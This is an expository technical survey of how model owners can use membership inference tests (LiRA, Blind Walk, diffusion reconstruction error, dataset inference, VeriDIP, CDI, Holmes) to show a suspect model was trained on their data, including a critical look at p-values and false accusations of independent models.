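The better models leaked less, so an owner cannot assume that a valuable model will have a strong fingerprint. But these percentages are averages over all members. Each model trained on roughly 25,000 or more images, so even 0.5% is over 100 images, and an owner may need only a few dozen.

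Setting the threshold is a bigger problem for an ownership claim. The figures in the table come from thresholds set on the tested model, using knowledge of which images were members. When Jebreel and colleagues set thresholds from the shadow models instead, they aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%. The actual rate on the CIFAR-10 models with stronger measures against overfitting averaged 0.033% and varied widely from model to model. If only 1% of the tested images were members, on average about a third of the flagged images would be false alarms.

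The set of images flagged at such strict thresholds also changed substantially when Jebreel and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with new random seeds. Rankings by likelihood ratio were more stable, although the very top of a single run's ranking was not. An owner who wants only a few samples should therefore choose ones that rank highly in several independent batches of shadow models.

### Blind Walk, for models that return only a label

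If the interface returns only a label, the tester cannot calculate a logit. Maini and colleagues designed *Blind Walk* for this situation, and it estimates how far a sample lies from the decision boundary, on the theory that training tends to push the boundary away from the training examples.

The tester picks a random direction, which for an image is a fixed pattern of small pixel changes. The tester adds this pattern repeatedly, querying the model after each step, until the label changes. If each step has length 0.5 and the label changes on the 14th step, the distance in that direction is 7. Maini and colleagues repeat this ten times with each of three kinds of random noise, so every sample yields 30 distances.

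A small neural network then reduces the 30 distances to one score. The owner trains this network on distances from their own model, using private training samples and public samples that the model was not trained on. The owner then applies the network to distances from the suspect model.

Maini and colleagues also tried a white-box method, MinGD, which uses the model's gradients to find the smallest change to a sample that would produce each of the other labels. Blind Walk usually worked better, even though it uses less information. When the suspect was the owner's CIFAR10 model itself, ten samples gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴² with Blind Walk and 10⁻⁴ with MinGD. They tentatively suggest that gradient searches are prone to numerical errors, and that a typical distance to the boundary is more informative than the shortest one.

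Estimates differ on how many queries Blind Walk needs. Maini and colleagues report fewer than 30,000 for 100 samples, or under 300 each, while Hu and colleagues say it takes 1,500 for a single sample. Step size could explain such a difference, since smaller steps measure the distance more precisely but take more queries. For example, 30 walks of 10 steps take 300 queries, and 30 walks of 50 steps take 1,500.

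Blind Walk also needs inputs that the tester can change gradually. Hu and colleagues point out that it therefore can't be applied directly to many tables of personal data, because there is no small step from one occupation to another. It shares the loss threshold's weakness, since the small network receives no information about what an image's distances would have been if the model had not trained on it. A single Blind Walk score is therefore weak evidence, and Maini and colleagues rely on the average over several samples.

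### Reconstruction error for diffusion models

For diffusion models, Jiang and colleagues use the error in restoring a noised image as the score. During training, such a model learns to predict the noise added to an image, and the score repeats this task on a fingerprint sample *x*:

1. Pick a random timestep, which determines the amount of noise, and mix the image with random noise ε: *x*ₜ = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · ε. The number *a* is near 1 at early timesteps, when the image is almost intact, and near 0 at late ones.
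2. Ask the model to predict the noise, and call its prediction ε̂.
3. Reconstruct the image in one step by removing the predicted noise: *x̂* = (*x*ₜ − √(1 − *a*) · ε̂) / √*a*.
4. Calculate the average squared difference between *x* and *x̂* over all pixels and color channels.
5. Repeat for 50 random timesteps and take the 25th percentile of the errors, so that a quarter of them are lower.

A low score suggests membership. The reason for using a percentile becomes clear from substituting the first formula into the third:

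error at timestep *t* = ((1 − *a*) / *a*) × average squared error in the predicted noise

The multiplier rises from about 0.01 when *a* is 0.99 to 99 when *a* is 0.01, so a few very noisy timesteps would dominate an ordinary average. On CIFAR-10, the 25th percentile also separated the owner's model from a public reference model better than the average, the median or the 10th percentile. Using more than 25 timesteps made little difference.

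Some images are easy to restore even for a model that has never seen them, so Jiang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each image. They train a group of 50 small networks on non-members to predict the mean and spread of the score from the image and a summary of its errors. They then set the threshold so that, according to this prediction, only a chosen share of non-members would score below it. This serves roughly the same purpose as LiRA's "without" curve but takes less compute. Training the 50 networks took about 100 hours on a single graphics processor. Training the CIFAR-10 diffusion model once took about 34 hours, so training 50 shadow models of that kind could take up to 1,700 hours.

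Jiang and colleagues report the accuracy of these scores partly as an *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen member looks more like a member than a randomly chosen non-member does. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On the owner's CIFAR-10 model, the AUC was 0.982, and the true positive rate was 0.629 at a nominal false positive rate of 10⁻⁴. For a model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the AUC was lower (0.879) but the true positive rate was higher (0.785). An owner would prefer the CelebA result, which supports Carlini and colleagues' warning against relying on averages. Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned three versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on 1,000 photographs, and found true positive rates between 0.793 and 0.838.

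These results are strong for single samples, but they come from models known to have trained on the images, under conditions the researchers controlled. A suspect model may have changed since the theft. The false positive rate is also nominal, meaning it is accurate only if the small networks correctly predict non-members' scores far into the tail. Confirming a rate of one in 10,000 directly would take tens of thousands of non-members.

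The tester has to supply a partly noised image at a chosen timestep and read the model's predicted noise. A commercial service that accepts a text prompt and returns a finished image allows neither, so the procedure assumes white-box access.

### Why single samples say little about language models

Membership tests for language models usually start with the model's average loss on a text's *tokens*, which are words or word fragments. Predictable text, like an easy image, has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Shadow models could correct for this, but training even one large language model is expensive, so most researchers have used weaker scores. Some of these scores reached AUCs of about 0.8 in tests that compared texts published before the model's training cutoff with texts published after it, but a score could do well on such a test by detecting newer topics and phrases.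 In tests without this flaw, the scores often barely beat guessing.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran a proper test, which takes a lot of compute. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on subsets of C4, a large collection of web text, and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models for each attack. They trained each model for one pass over its text, with 20 tokens per parameter.

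Under these conditions, the AUC was highest for the model with 85 million parameters, at 0.699, and only 0.553 for the one with about 1 billion. More shadow models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. In another test, Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for a model trained on about 7 million texts, and 713 of them were members. Half the texts in the pool were members, so selecting the highest scores raised the odds of membership only from even to about 2.5 to 1.

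Membership inference is difficult partly because the model sees each text only once, among millions of others. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. In a larger model trained for ten passes, it rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. Texts seen late in training were easier to identify than earlier ones, which suggests that a text's effect fades as training continues. Longer texts also tended to be easier to identify.

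Chance in the training run also matters. For many members, the probability that LiRA would identify them was close to 50% and varied enough that a different order of training batches could reverse the verdict. The owner of a language model would do better with long texts that appeared repeatedly or late in training, and would still need to combine many of them.

These results do not show how well LiRA would work on today's largest models, which are far bigger. LiRA's accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with model size when the data grew in proportion, but it rose with size when Hayes and colleagues kept the data fixed at about 8.3 million texts. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) still calls LiRA the "gold standard for high-precision inference", but notes that needing hundreds of shadow models limits its use at scale.

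### Why an owner is better placed than an attacker

An outside attacker using the full version of LiRA must train new shadow models for each new batch of records. The owner knows which records will serve as evidence and can therefore train the shadow models in advance, as Hu and colleagues point out. The owner can then reuse those models to score every fingerprint sample against every future suspect model.

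The owner can also reject samples that would give weak evidence, while an attacker interested in one patient's record has to use that one. Carlini and colleagues measure how well the two curves separate by dividing the distance between their means by the sum of their standard deviations. This gives 5.1/2.0, or about 2.6, for the damaged character in the example and about 0.1 for the common one. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images cluster near 0 on this measure, but test images they added to the training data with random labels scored much higher.

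If the suspect model is a direct copy, the owner knows the architecture, data and augmentation used to train it, which a membership inference attacker would have to guess. The owner can also set aside records from the same source as the training data and never train on them. Querying the suspect with these records shows how often the chosen threshold gives false positives on that model, which helps check thresholds taken from shadow models.

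The owner knows much less about an innocent suspect. Shadow models trained without a sample show how the owner's training method behaves without it, but another developer may have used more data or a better architecture. If that developer's model can read damaged characters in general, it may give the right answer with 0.93 confidence without having seen the owner's scan, and the likelihood ratio will still be about 4,000.

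## Combining the scores into an ownership verdict

When an owner scores a suspect model on 20 fingerprint samples, some of the scores will probably be misleading. To make an accusation, the owner has to combine them into one verdict and state how often the same procedure would implicate an innocent model. Most methods average the scores or count the flagged samples. Combining many samples partly cancels out random variation while preserving the effect of training.

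### Why many weak scores make strong evidence

Maini and colleagues worked out the effect of pooling for a simple classifier. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two sets of features. The first set is a fixed vector multiplied by *y*, so it is enough to identify the label. The second set is *D* random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², unrelated to the label. The classifier multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. Its weights start at zero, and training passes once over *m* examples, adding *y* times each example's features to the weights.

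The weights on the random features therefore end up as a sum of the training examples' own random numbers, each multiplied by its label. If the model sees a training example again, the example's random numbers match one term of that sum. On average, this match raises the example's *margin* (its label times the classifier's output) by *D*σ². A new example gets no such boost. The other terms in the sum also shift the margin, but at random, with a standard deviation of about σ²√(*mD*). Measured in standard deviations, the effect of training is

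*D*σ² / (σ²√(*mD*)) = √(*D*/*m*)

With *D* = 900 random features and *m* = 50,000 training examples, the average margins of training and new examples differ by only 0.13 standard deviations. Maini and colleagues put the chance of correctly classifying a single example at 52.6%, which is about what the best possible cutoff achieves. The formula in their theorem, Φ(√(*D*/2*m*)), gives 53.8% because it is actually the chance that a random training example has a larger margin than a random new one. (Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.)

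Now suppose the tester averages the margins of *k* training examples and compares the result with the average for *k* new ones. The expected gap is still *D*σ², but its standard deviation falls to about σ²√(2*mD*/*k*). Maini and colleagues consider a tester who pools the whole training set, so that *k* = *m*. The gap is then 21 standard deviations, and a threshold halfway between 0 and *D*σ² gives the wrong verdict with a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. The same reasoning gives results for smaller pools:

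| Training examples pooled | Gap in standard deviations | Chance of a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.67 | 63% |
| 500 | 2.1 | 86% |
| 2,400 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 50,000 | 21 | almost certain |

Maini and colleagues conclude that the success of the pooled test does not depend on the size of the training set, but this is true only because their pool grows with the training set. With a fixed pool of 50 samples, the test would get weaker as the training set grew. The linear model explains why pooling helps, but not why 50 samples were enough in their experiments. The neural networks they tested must carry much stronger traces of their training data than the linear model does.

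### Fifty samples in practice

For real models, Maini and colleagues use a small network to turn each sample's distances to the decision boundary, described earlier, into a single score. The owner draws equal numbers of private training samples and public samples, scores them all on the suspect model, and compares the two averages with a one-sided *t-test*. The test's p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large by chance if the two groups had the same true average. If the p-value is below the chosen significance level, the verdict is "stolen". Otherwise it is "inconclusive", because a weak result does not show that the model wasn't stolen.

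Their main finding is that an owner can claim theft of a model or its data with more than 99% confidence (a p-value below 0.01) while exposing only 50 training samples. In many cases, 20 to 40 were enough. They tested this on CIFAR10, CIFAR100, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of house number photos.

The test also worked when the owner's data was only part of the suspect model's training data. Maini and colleagues trained models on a separate set of house-number images plus a varying share of the owner's images, and tested each model with ten samples. The p-value was 0.31 for the model trained on none of the owner's images, 0.008 for the one trained on 30% of them, and 0.003 for the one trained on all of them.

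An owner can, to some extent, expose fewer training samples by making more queries about each one, or make fewer queries by exposing more samples. For most types of theft, measuring ten distances per sample worked about as well as measuring 30, with two-thirds fewer queries. Beyond ten, exposing a new sample added more evidence than measuring more distances for an old one.

The smallest published p-values could be much more extreme than the result an owner would get in a dispute. For a direct copy of the CIFAR10 model, the reported p-value from ten samples was about 10⁻⁴², but this figure combines 100 tests, each with a fresh random draw of samples. Maini and colleagues combined the results using the *harmonic mean*, which gives the smallest values the most weight. If one test had a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁴ and the other 99 had p-values of 0.01, the harmonic mean would still be 10⁻⁴². The 100 draws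 could also involve up to 1,000 different private images, whereas an owner would expose ten and run one test.

### VeriDIP's test

Hu and colleagues also compare private samples with public ones, but they use simpler scores and choose the private samples more carefully. VeriDIP has five steps:

1. Take *n* fingerprint samples and *n* public samples.
2. Score all of them on the suspect model, using either one loss threshold for every sample or the likelihood ratio.
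3. Subtract the public average from the fingerprint average. Call the difference *F*.
4. Convert *F* to a p-value: *p* = 1 − Φ(*F*√*n* / √(σ₀² + σ₁²)), where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of the scores in the two groups.
5. Accuse the suspect if *p* is below the significance level.

In the earlier example, a test flagged eight of 20 fingerprint samples. Suppose it also flagged two of 20 public samples. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, *F* is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. The variances are 0.24 and 0.09, so *F* is about 2.3 times its standard error and the p-value is about 0.01. The earlier calculation gave a lower p-value, 0.0004, for the same eight flags because it treated the false positive rate of 10% as known. VeriDIP has to estimate that rate from 20 public samples, which adds uncertainty.

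Hu and colleagues give the formula twice, once correctly and once with *n* where √*n* should be. If their code contained this error, the p-value in the example would be about 10⁻²⁵ instead of 0.01. Their results suggest that the code is right. With the likelihood ratio, their own CIFAR-10 model reached a p-value of 0.01 at 23 random samples and about 10⁻¹⁰ at 200. If the result at 23 samples is scaled up to 200, the correct formula gives about 3 × 10⁻¹² and the incorrect one gives about 10⁻⁹⁰.

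The table shows how many training samples Hu and colleagues had to expose to verify the owner's own model at a significance level of 0.01. They selected the samples with the highest loss ratio η. Fashion-MNIST contains clothing images, Adult contains census data, and Health contains medical records and insurance claims.

| Dataset | Loss threshold: random → selected | Likelihood ratio: random → selected |
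|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42 → 5 | 23 → 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 27 → 5 | 17 → 5 |
| Adult | failed → failed | 460 → 5 |
| Health | failed → 83 | 250 → 8 |

Selection helped most with the two models that memorized least. The Adult model's accuracy was only 0.8 percentage points higher on its training data than on new data, so a random record provided almost no evidence. The p-value depends on *F*√*n*, so reaching the same p-value with 5 records instead of 460 requires an average difference nearly ten times as large relative to the spread of scores.

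VeriDIP saved even more queries on Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10. By Hu and colleagues' count, dataset inference needed 15,000 queries to test ten images, up from 10,000 on CIFAR-10, while VeriDIP needed ten. These counts seem to leave out the public samples, which both methods also have to query, but including them would not change the ratios. Hu and colleagues also say VeriDIP exposes far fewer training samples, but both methods used ten in this comparison.

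The saving has a price, since VeriDIP needs the suspect's probabilities, while Blind Walk works with labels alone.

### Can ten samples give a p-value of 10⁻⁹?

With ten fingerprint samples and ten Fashion-MNIST images for comparison, Hu and colleagues report a p-value of 10⁻⁹ using the loss threshold. The CIFAR-10 figure is 10⁻⁷. An *exact permutation test*, which makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, shows why these numbers are too small to take literally. It counts the ways to divide the 20 scores into two groups of ten, and how many of those divisions give a difference between the averages at least as large as the observed one.

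Twenty samples can be divided into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways. If an innocent model treats the fingerprint and public samples alike, every division is equally likely. The strongest possible result is that all ten fingerprint samples score higher than all ten public samples, which has a probability of 1/184,756, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶. With five samples in each group, the lowest possible probability is 1/252, or about 0.004, but Hu and colleagues report 10⁻⁶ from five samples for some models.

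The smaller p-values come from assuming that the average difference follows a normal curve, even in its far tail, and that the standard deviations are known, although ten samples give only a rough estimate of them. For a difference of six standard errors, the p-value is about 10⁻⁹ under the normal curve and about 6 × 10⁻⁶ under the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviations.

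This matters less at a significance level of 0.01. With five samples in each group, an exact test can reach that level if nearly all the fingerprint samples score higher than the public ones. With four, the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. An exact test can still change borderline results. In the example with eight flags against two, the result just passes at 0.01 under the normal approximation but fails under the exact test, where the p-value is about 0.03. An owner who screens thousands of models needs much smaller p-values, and an exact test needs at least 12 samples in each group to go below one in a million.

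Adding samples does not help if the two groups are not comparable. VeriDIP's fingerprint samples are unusual by design, while its public samples are random. An independently trained model will probably do worse on a damaged character than on a random public image, which makes a false accusation less likely. But selecting by η can also pick very clear characters, and any well-trained model would have a lower loss on those than on random images. The p-value would then reflect how easy the samples are, and would shrink as the owner added more of them.

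An owner can avoid this problem before training the final model. The owner could rank the candidate records with shadow models, randomly leave out half of the best ones, and keep those records for later comparison. If an innocent developer has seen neither half, only chance determines which half that developer's model handles better, so the exact test is valid. However, the owner's model cannot learn from the records left out.

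### Verdicts from a trained model or from clustering

In MeFA, the verdict comes from the trained *authentication model*, which needs only the output that the suspect's interface returns. Liu and colleagues designed the method to protect data and describe proof of model ownership as a by-product. They report that the method still works when the suspect's developer has applied common defenses against membership inference.

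A trained authentication model could detect patterns that an average hides, such as strong signs of membership for half of the fingerprint samples and none for the rest. However, its output is not a p-value, so the owner has to measure its false positive rate by running it on many models known to be independent. Even if it flagged none of 50 such models, the true rate could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. The test would also provide little evidence about types of model it did not include.

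*Robust and Lossless Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks via Pooled Membership Inference* (Wu, 2022) proposes a method that needs neither shadow models nor a trained classifier. The owner prepares several small sets of images, all of the same class, only one of which was in the training data. For every image, the owner records the last layer's outputs before the model converts them to probabilities. The owner then measures how much these outputs differ between sets and clusters similar sets. If the clustering separates one set from the rest, the method identifies it as the set from the training data.

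The procedure assumes that exactly one of the sets was in the training data. If the model was trained on none of them, one set may still stand out by chance. With 20 comparable sets, it would be the owner's set one time in 20, so a single match is weak evidence. If the procedure were repeated with images from four classes and the results were independent, the chance of a false match in all four would be one in 160,000.

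### CDI and the claim to a collection of images

*CDI*, by Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, adapts dataset inference for artists and photo agencies that want to know whether an image generator was trained on their work. Pooling scores across images is necessary because tests on single images are so weak. They tested four existing attacks on eight large diffusion models. At a per-image false positive rate of 1%, the attacks identified between 1.0% and 2.2% of training images on average, so the weakest was no better than guessing. The highest rate for any attack on any model was 5.6%.

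CDI compares published images that the owner suspects were used with unpublished images by the same creator:

1. Measure several features of each image on the suspect model, including the results of existing attacks and the error in the predicted noise at ten noise levels.
2. Use 80% of the images to train a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to tell published images from unpublished ones.
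3. Apply the classifier to the remaining 20%, and rotate the groups until every image has received a score from a classifier that did not train on it.
4. Compare the average scores of the published and unpublished images with a t-test.

The rotation is important because a classifier can memorize its training images, and scoring them would exaggerate the difference. The easiest case was a model trained on about 80,000 captioned photographs, where 70 suspect images were enough for a p-value below 0.01. Models trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet needed more. For one of these, Dubiński and colleagues reduced the number from 20,000 to 2,000 by adding three new features to those from existing attacks.

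Dubiński and colleagues also measured how much the t-test contributes by comparing it with a rule that judges each set of 1,000 images by its single highest score. At a 1% false positive rate for sets, the rule identified none of the training sets for one high-resolution model, while the t-test identified 94%. For another model, the rule identified 10% and the t-test 25%. They conclude that statistical testing is crucial, but the rule uses only one of the 1,000 scores, so the result is better evidence for averaging the scores than for the t-test in particular.

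The suspect's developer may have used only some of the published images. For some models, CDI still worked when more than 80% of the suspected images were not used in training, but it needs more images then because the unused ones dilute the average. If half the images were used, the expected difference is half as large, and the owner needs roughly four times as many images to detect it, or about 25 times as many if only a fifth were used.

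As a control, Dubiński and colleagues ran the test with 10,000 "suspect" images that the models had not trained on. The average p-values were about 0.4, so the test did not identify these images as training data. The suspect and comparison images came from the same collection, but a real artist may find it hard to provide comparable unpublished work. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that sketches of released works could serve. That seems risky because the classifier might learn to tell sketches from finished pictures, and the p-value could then be tiny even for a model that had never trained on the artist's work.

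Like the test of Jiang and colleagues, CDI requires access to the model's noise predictions, which a public image service normally does not provide. Without access to the model's other internals, CDI needs about a third more images on average. Its verdict applies to the collection as a whole and does not identify which images the developer used. For claims about individual records, *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) adds to existing attacks a step that limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of non-members among the records flagged.

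### Counting hits on a private evidence set

Jiang and colleagues use similar pooling to show that one diffusion model derives from another. Their procedure returns "verified" only if the results meet both requirements described earlier, which they call memorization detection and separation.

In memorization detection, the verifier counts a *hit* whenever the suspect model's error in restoring an evidence image is below that image's threshold. If the nominal false positive rate of 0.001 per sample is correct and the results are independent, the number of hits on an innocent model follows a binomial distribution, with an average of five for 5,000 images. The verifier calculates the probability that an innocent model would produce at least the observed number of hits, and the suspect meets the criterion if this probability is below 10⁻⁶.

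Only 20 hits are needed to reach that level. The p-value is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ for 19 hits and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for 20, so hits on just 0.4% of the evidence images can lead to an accusation. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the assumed rate of 0.001. The table shows how often an innocent model would produce at least 20 hits if the true rate were higher.

| True false positive rate for samples | Average hits on 5,000 images | Chance of at least 20 hits |
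|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | about 3 in 10 million |
| 0.002 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 0.003 | 15 | 12% |
| 0.004 | 20 | 53% |
| 0.005 | 25 | 87% |

If the actual false-positive rate were 0.005, the verifier would judge each image correctly 99.5% of the time for an innocent model but would still usually accuse that model. False accusations become more likely as the evidence set grows. With only 1,000 images, the verifier needs ten hits, and a rate of 0.005 produces that many about 3% of the time. Pooling more images reduces random error, but it also makes a small error in the assumed rate look like strong evidence.

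Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the binomial calculation is valid only if the decisions on single images have the assumed false positive rate. The actual rate could plausibly be higher. They fit the thresholds once for each owner and keep them fixed for every suspect derived from that owner's model, so if an independent developer's model is better at restoring images, its errors will fall below the thresholds more often than expected.

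The separation criterion compares the owner's model with public reference models and does not involve the suspect. For each reference model, the verifier subtracts the reference's error on every evidence image from the owner's model's error. The average difference must favor the owner's model with a p-value below 10⁻⁶, and the ratio of its size to the standard deviation of the differences, known as *Cohen's d*, must be greater than 2. With 5,000 images, a ratio of about 0.07 is enough to satisfy the p-value requirement, so in practice the minimum ratio of 2 determines whether the criterion is met.

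The owner's CIFAR-10 model had a ratio of 23.9 against a public model also trained on CIFAR-10. Versions of Stable Diffusion that Jiang and colleagues had fine-tuned on 1,000 photographs only just passed, with ratios between 2.36 and 2.65 against public models with the same base. The CIFAR-10 result is puzzling because the evidence images came from the standard CIFAR-10 training set. Jiang and colleagues state that the reference models did not train on the evidence images, but if this one used the full training set, as is usual, it did train on them, and the large ratio must have some other cause.

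The separation criterion can expose a false claimant whose own model has not memorized the evidence images. But it doesn't protect an innocent suspect, because a genuine owner who meets it once will meet it in every later case. Jiang and colleagues reason that the combined false positive rate for models cannot exceed 10⁻⁶ because both criteria must be met. This is correct if the binomial assumption holds, but, as they recognize, the guarantee then comes entirely from memorization detection.

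Two simple changes could make the procedure much safer. The first is to require more hits. On the owner's CIFAR-10 model, the thresholds flagged 75% of members, which would be about 3,750 hits in a set of 5,000. A verifier could therefore require 500 hits instead of 20 and still easily identify a direct copy, while a model that wasn't trained on the set and had a true hit rate of 0.005 would have almost no chance of reaching 500. The second is to test the suspect model on held-out images from the same source. If it produced 25 hits on the evidence set and about 25 on 5,000 held-out images, the hits would just be a sign that the model generalizes well, not that it memorized the evidence set.

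## How independent models come to be wrongly accused

An ownership test can give a tiny p-value for a model whose developer never had the owner's model or data. A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out other innocent ones. Two research teams have found that dataset inference, the test by Maini and colleagues, flags models trained on entirely separate images. Dishonest owners can also craft evidence to implicate innocent models.

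### The theoretical case against dataset inference

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, started from the simple classifier that Maini and colleagues had used to explain pooling, in which each example has *D* random features besides the ones that identify its label. The owner flags the suspect if the average margin of *k* private examples exceeds that of *k* public ones by more than *D*σ²/2. If the suspect trained on *m* different examples from the same distribution, the probability of a false positive is

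1 − Φ(√(*kD*) / (2√(2*m*)))

With *D* = 10 and 50,000 training examples, this probability is 0.309 even when the owner reveals 10,000 samples. The same formula gives 0.49 when the owner reveals ten samples, and still gives 0.13 when the owner reveals all 50,000.

The formula agrees with the one Maini and colleagues used, so the dispute is about *D*. With the 900 random features in the earlier example, revealing 10,000 samples would reduce the probability to about one in a million. Szyller and colleagues argue that so many random features would swamp the useful ones. They assume that the vector of useful features has length at most 1/√*m* and that each random feature has variance above 1/(10√*m*). Under these assumptions, the classifier's accuracy on new data cannot exceed Φ(10/√*D*), which is 99.9% for *D* = 10 but only 62% for *D* = 1,000.

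This conclusion depends on the theorem's limit on the length of the useful-feature vector. If the vector were a little over three times that limit, a classifier with 900 random features could be right more than 99.9% of the time, and the pooled test would work well on it. The theorem therefore shows that dataset inference can fail on accurate linear models, but not that it usually does.

The figure of 0.309 also depends on the cutoff. A cutoff halfway between 0 and *D*σ² balances the two kinds of error, so the test also misses 30.9% of copies. Requiring a p-value below 0.01 would flag only 1% of independent classifiers, but would catch about 9% of copies. The test makes these errors because it has too little evidence in this setting, not because it is biased against innocent developers.

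For neural networks, Szyller and colleagues use a *generalization bound*, which limits how far a model's performance on its training data can differ from its performance on new data. They consider two networks with the same architecture, trained on separate datasets from the same distribution. With probability at least one half, the networks' expected margins differ by at most a quantity ε, however many samples the owner reveals. They conclude that dataset inference will produce false positives with probability at least one half.

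That last step is doubtful, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. If two models have similar margins, the test should give both the same verdict, but that verdict could be "inconclusive". Also, ε grows with the size of the weights in every layer, so for a real network it may be larger than the gap the test measures.

### Models trained on separate images

In the original experiments, the independent control model had trained on the standard CIFAR test images, which the owner also used as public samples. Szyller and colleagues point out that the owner's scoring network had trained on these images too, which probably made the test look better than it is. The control also had an unusual advantage because, having trained on the public images, it should respond better to them than to the private ones, the opposite of the pattern the test is meant to detect.

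They therefore split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images randomly and equally between the owner and an imaginary independent developer, and kept the test images as the public samples. They did the same with CIFAR-100. The table gives averages over five runs with ten private samples. The score gap is the average private score minus the average public score.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10: score gap, p-value | CIFAR-100: score gap, p-value |
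|---|---|---|
| Owner's model | 1.62, about 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.80, about 10⁻³⁰ |
| Independent model, trained on the other half | 1.14, about 10⁻⁸ | 0.32, about 10⁻² |
| Original control, trained on the public images | −0.29, 0.46 | −0.37, 0.67 |

The test would wrongly accuse the independent CIFAR-10 model at any usual significance level, while the CIFAR-100 result is borderline. Revealing up to 100 samples made the evidence against the independent model look stronger. Szyller and colleagues tried two fixes on CIFAR-10, but neither prevented the false accusation. Adding some of the independent developer's images to the scoring network's training data gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹, and enlarging the network from two layers to four gave about 10⁻⁷.

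The paper attributes the false positives to models having similar margins when they train on similar data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the independent model trained on neither the private nor the public images. If both groups were random draws from the same distribution, the model should have responded to them about equally well. The standard training and test images may differ slightly, or the code may have processed them differently. The scoring network may also have learned quirks of the private images it trained on. An owner could narrow down the cause by using public samples withheld at random from the owner's half, and by testing with images the scoring network had never seen.

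Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Holmes*, found the same problem in fine-tuned models. They too split the CIFAR-10 training images into separate halves, then used them to fine-tune networks that had already trained on ImageNet. Dataset inference flagged all three independent models:

- a ResNet18 fine-tuned on one half, as a copy of a VGG16 (another standard image classifier) fine-tuned on the other half, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁸
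- that VGG16, as a copy of the ResNet18, at about 10⁻²⁸
- a VGG16 fine-tuned on a noisy version of its half, also as a copy of the ResNet18, at about 10⁻²¹, although its accuracy was only 63.5%

The test also failed on two independent versions of CLIP, a large model trained on captioned images. One had trained on 200 ImageNet classes that were not among the owner's 200, yet its score gap of 0.54 and p-value of about 10⁻⁸ were the same as those of an exact copy. Overlapping subjects cannot easily explain this result. In the CIFAR-10 version of the experiment, the independent model had a p-value of about 10⁻⁹, while two real copies, made by querying the owner's model, had p-values of 0.28 and 0.26, so no threshold could have flagged those two copies without also flagging the independent model.

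Zhu and colleagues built their own test, Holmes, around two reference models that resemble the owner's. The first is the owner's model fine-tuned on altered versions of the 10% of training images that it fits best, all with the same label, to disrupt what it learned from them. The second is the original pre-trained network fine-tuned without the half of the images that the owner's model fits best. A classifier then learns to distinguish the owner's model from the second by how their outputs differ from those of the first. Holmes cleared the independent CLIP models, with p-values of 0.20 and 0.99. Without the second reference model, the p-value for the independent CIFAR-10 model dropped to about 10⁻¹⁰.

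The test apparently needs an example of an innocent model that is similar to the owner's. But there is still little evidence that Holmes protects innocent developers. Zhu and colleagues report correct verdicts on five independent models across their main experiments. With so few models, Holmes could still wrongly accuse up to 45% of independent models, at the 95% confidence level.

### Would atypical samples protect the innocent?

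VeriDIP performed much better than dataset inference on independent models. Hu and colleagues report average p-values of around 10⁻¹ on all four datasets, with both random and selected samples. Many of these independent models had trained on separate data from the same distribution, as in the experiment by Szyller and colleagues. Some of the difference may be because VeriDIP uses losses or likelihood ratios, while dataset inference uses a trained scoring network.

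Hu and colleagues say that VeriDIP's false positive rate for models is zero, but average p-values cannot establish that. Each average covers at least 200 trials, and it would be about 0.1 even if 80% of the trials gave 0.001, which is low enough to flag a model at a significance level of 0.01, and the rest gave 0.5. Even a perfectly calibrated test will flag 1% of independent models at that level.

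Choosing atypical samples should in principle help prevent false accusations, because an independent model will probably do worse on them than on random public images. One of the Holmes experiments seems to contradict this. When Zhu and colleagues used the training images with the highest loss, the p-value for the independent model was about 10⁻¹³, compared with 0.20 for the images with the lowest loss and 0.59 for random training images.

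However, the Holmes experiment ranked the images by the loss of the owner's model after training. A high loss means the model failed to memorize the image, so the image is a poor fingerprint. The result therefore counts against choosing samples just because they are hard, but not against choosing them by influence.

Comparing atypical private samples with ordinary public ones makes copies harder to catch, and it doesn't protect an independent developer whose model happens to be good at unusual images. Using randomly withheld candidates for comparison, as suggested earlier, avoids both problems.

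Pairing the candidates makes this more precise. Suppose the owner matches 40 damaged characters into 20 similar pairs and flips a coin for each pair to decide which character goes into the training data. An independent model will respond better to the chosen character in about ten pairs. The chance that it does so in 17 or more is about 0.0013, and in all 20 about one in a million. These figures hold even if the model is excellent at reading damaged characters, because its development did not depend on the coin flips.

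### Why nobody can rerun the suspect's training

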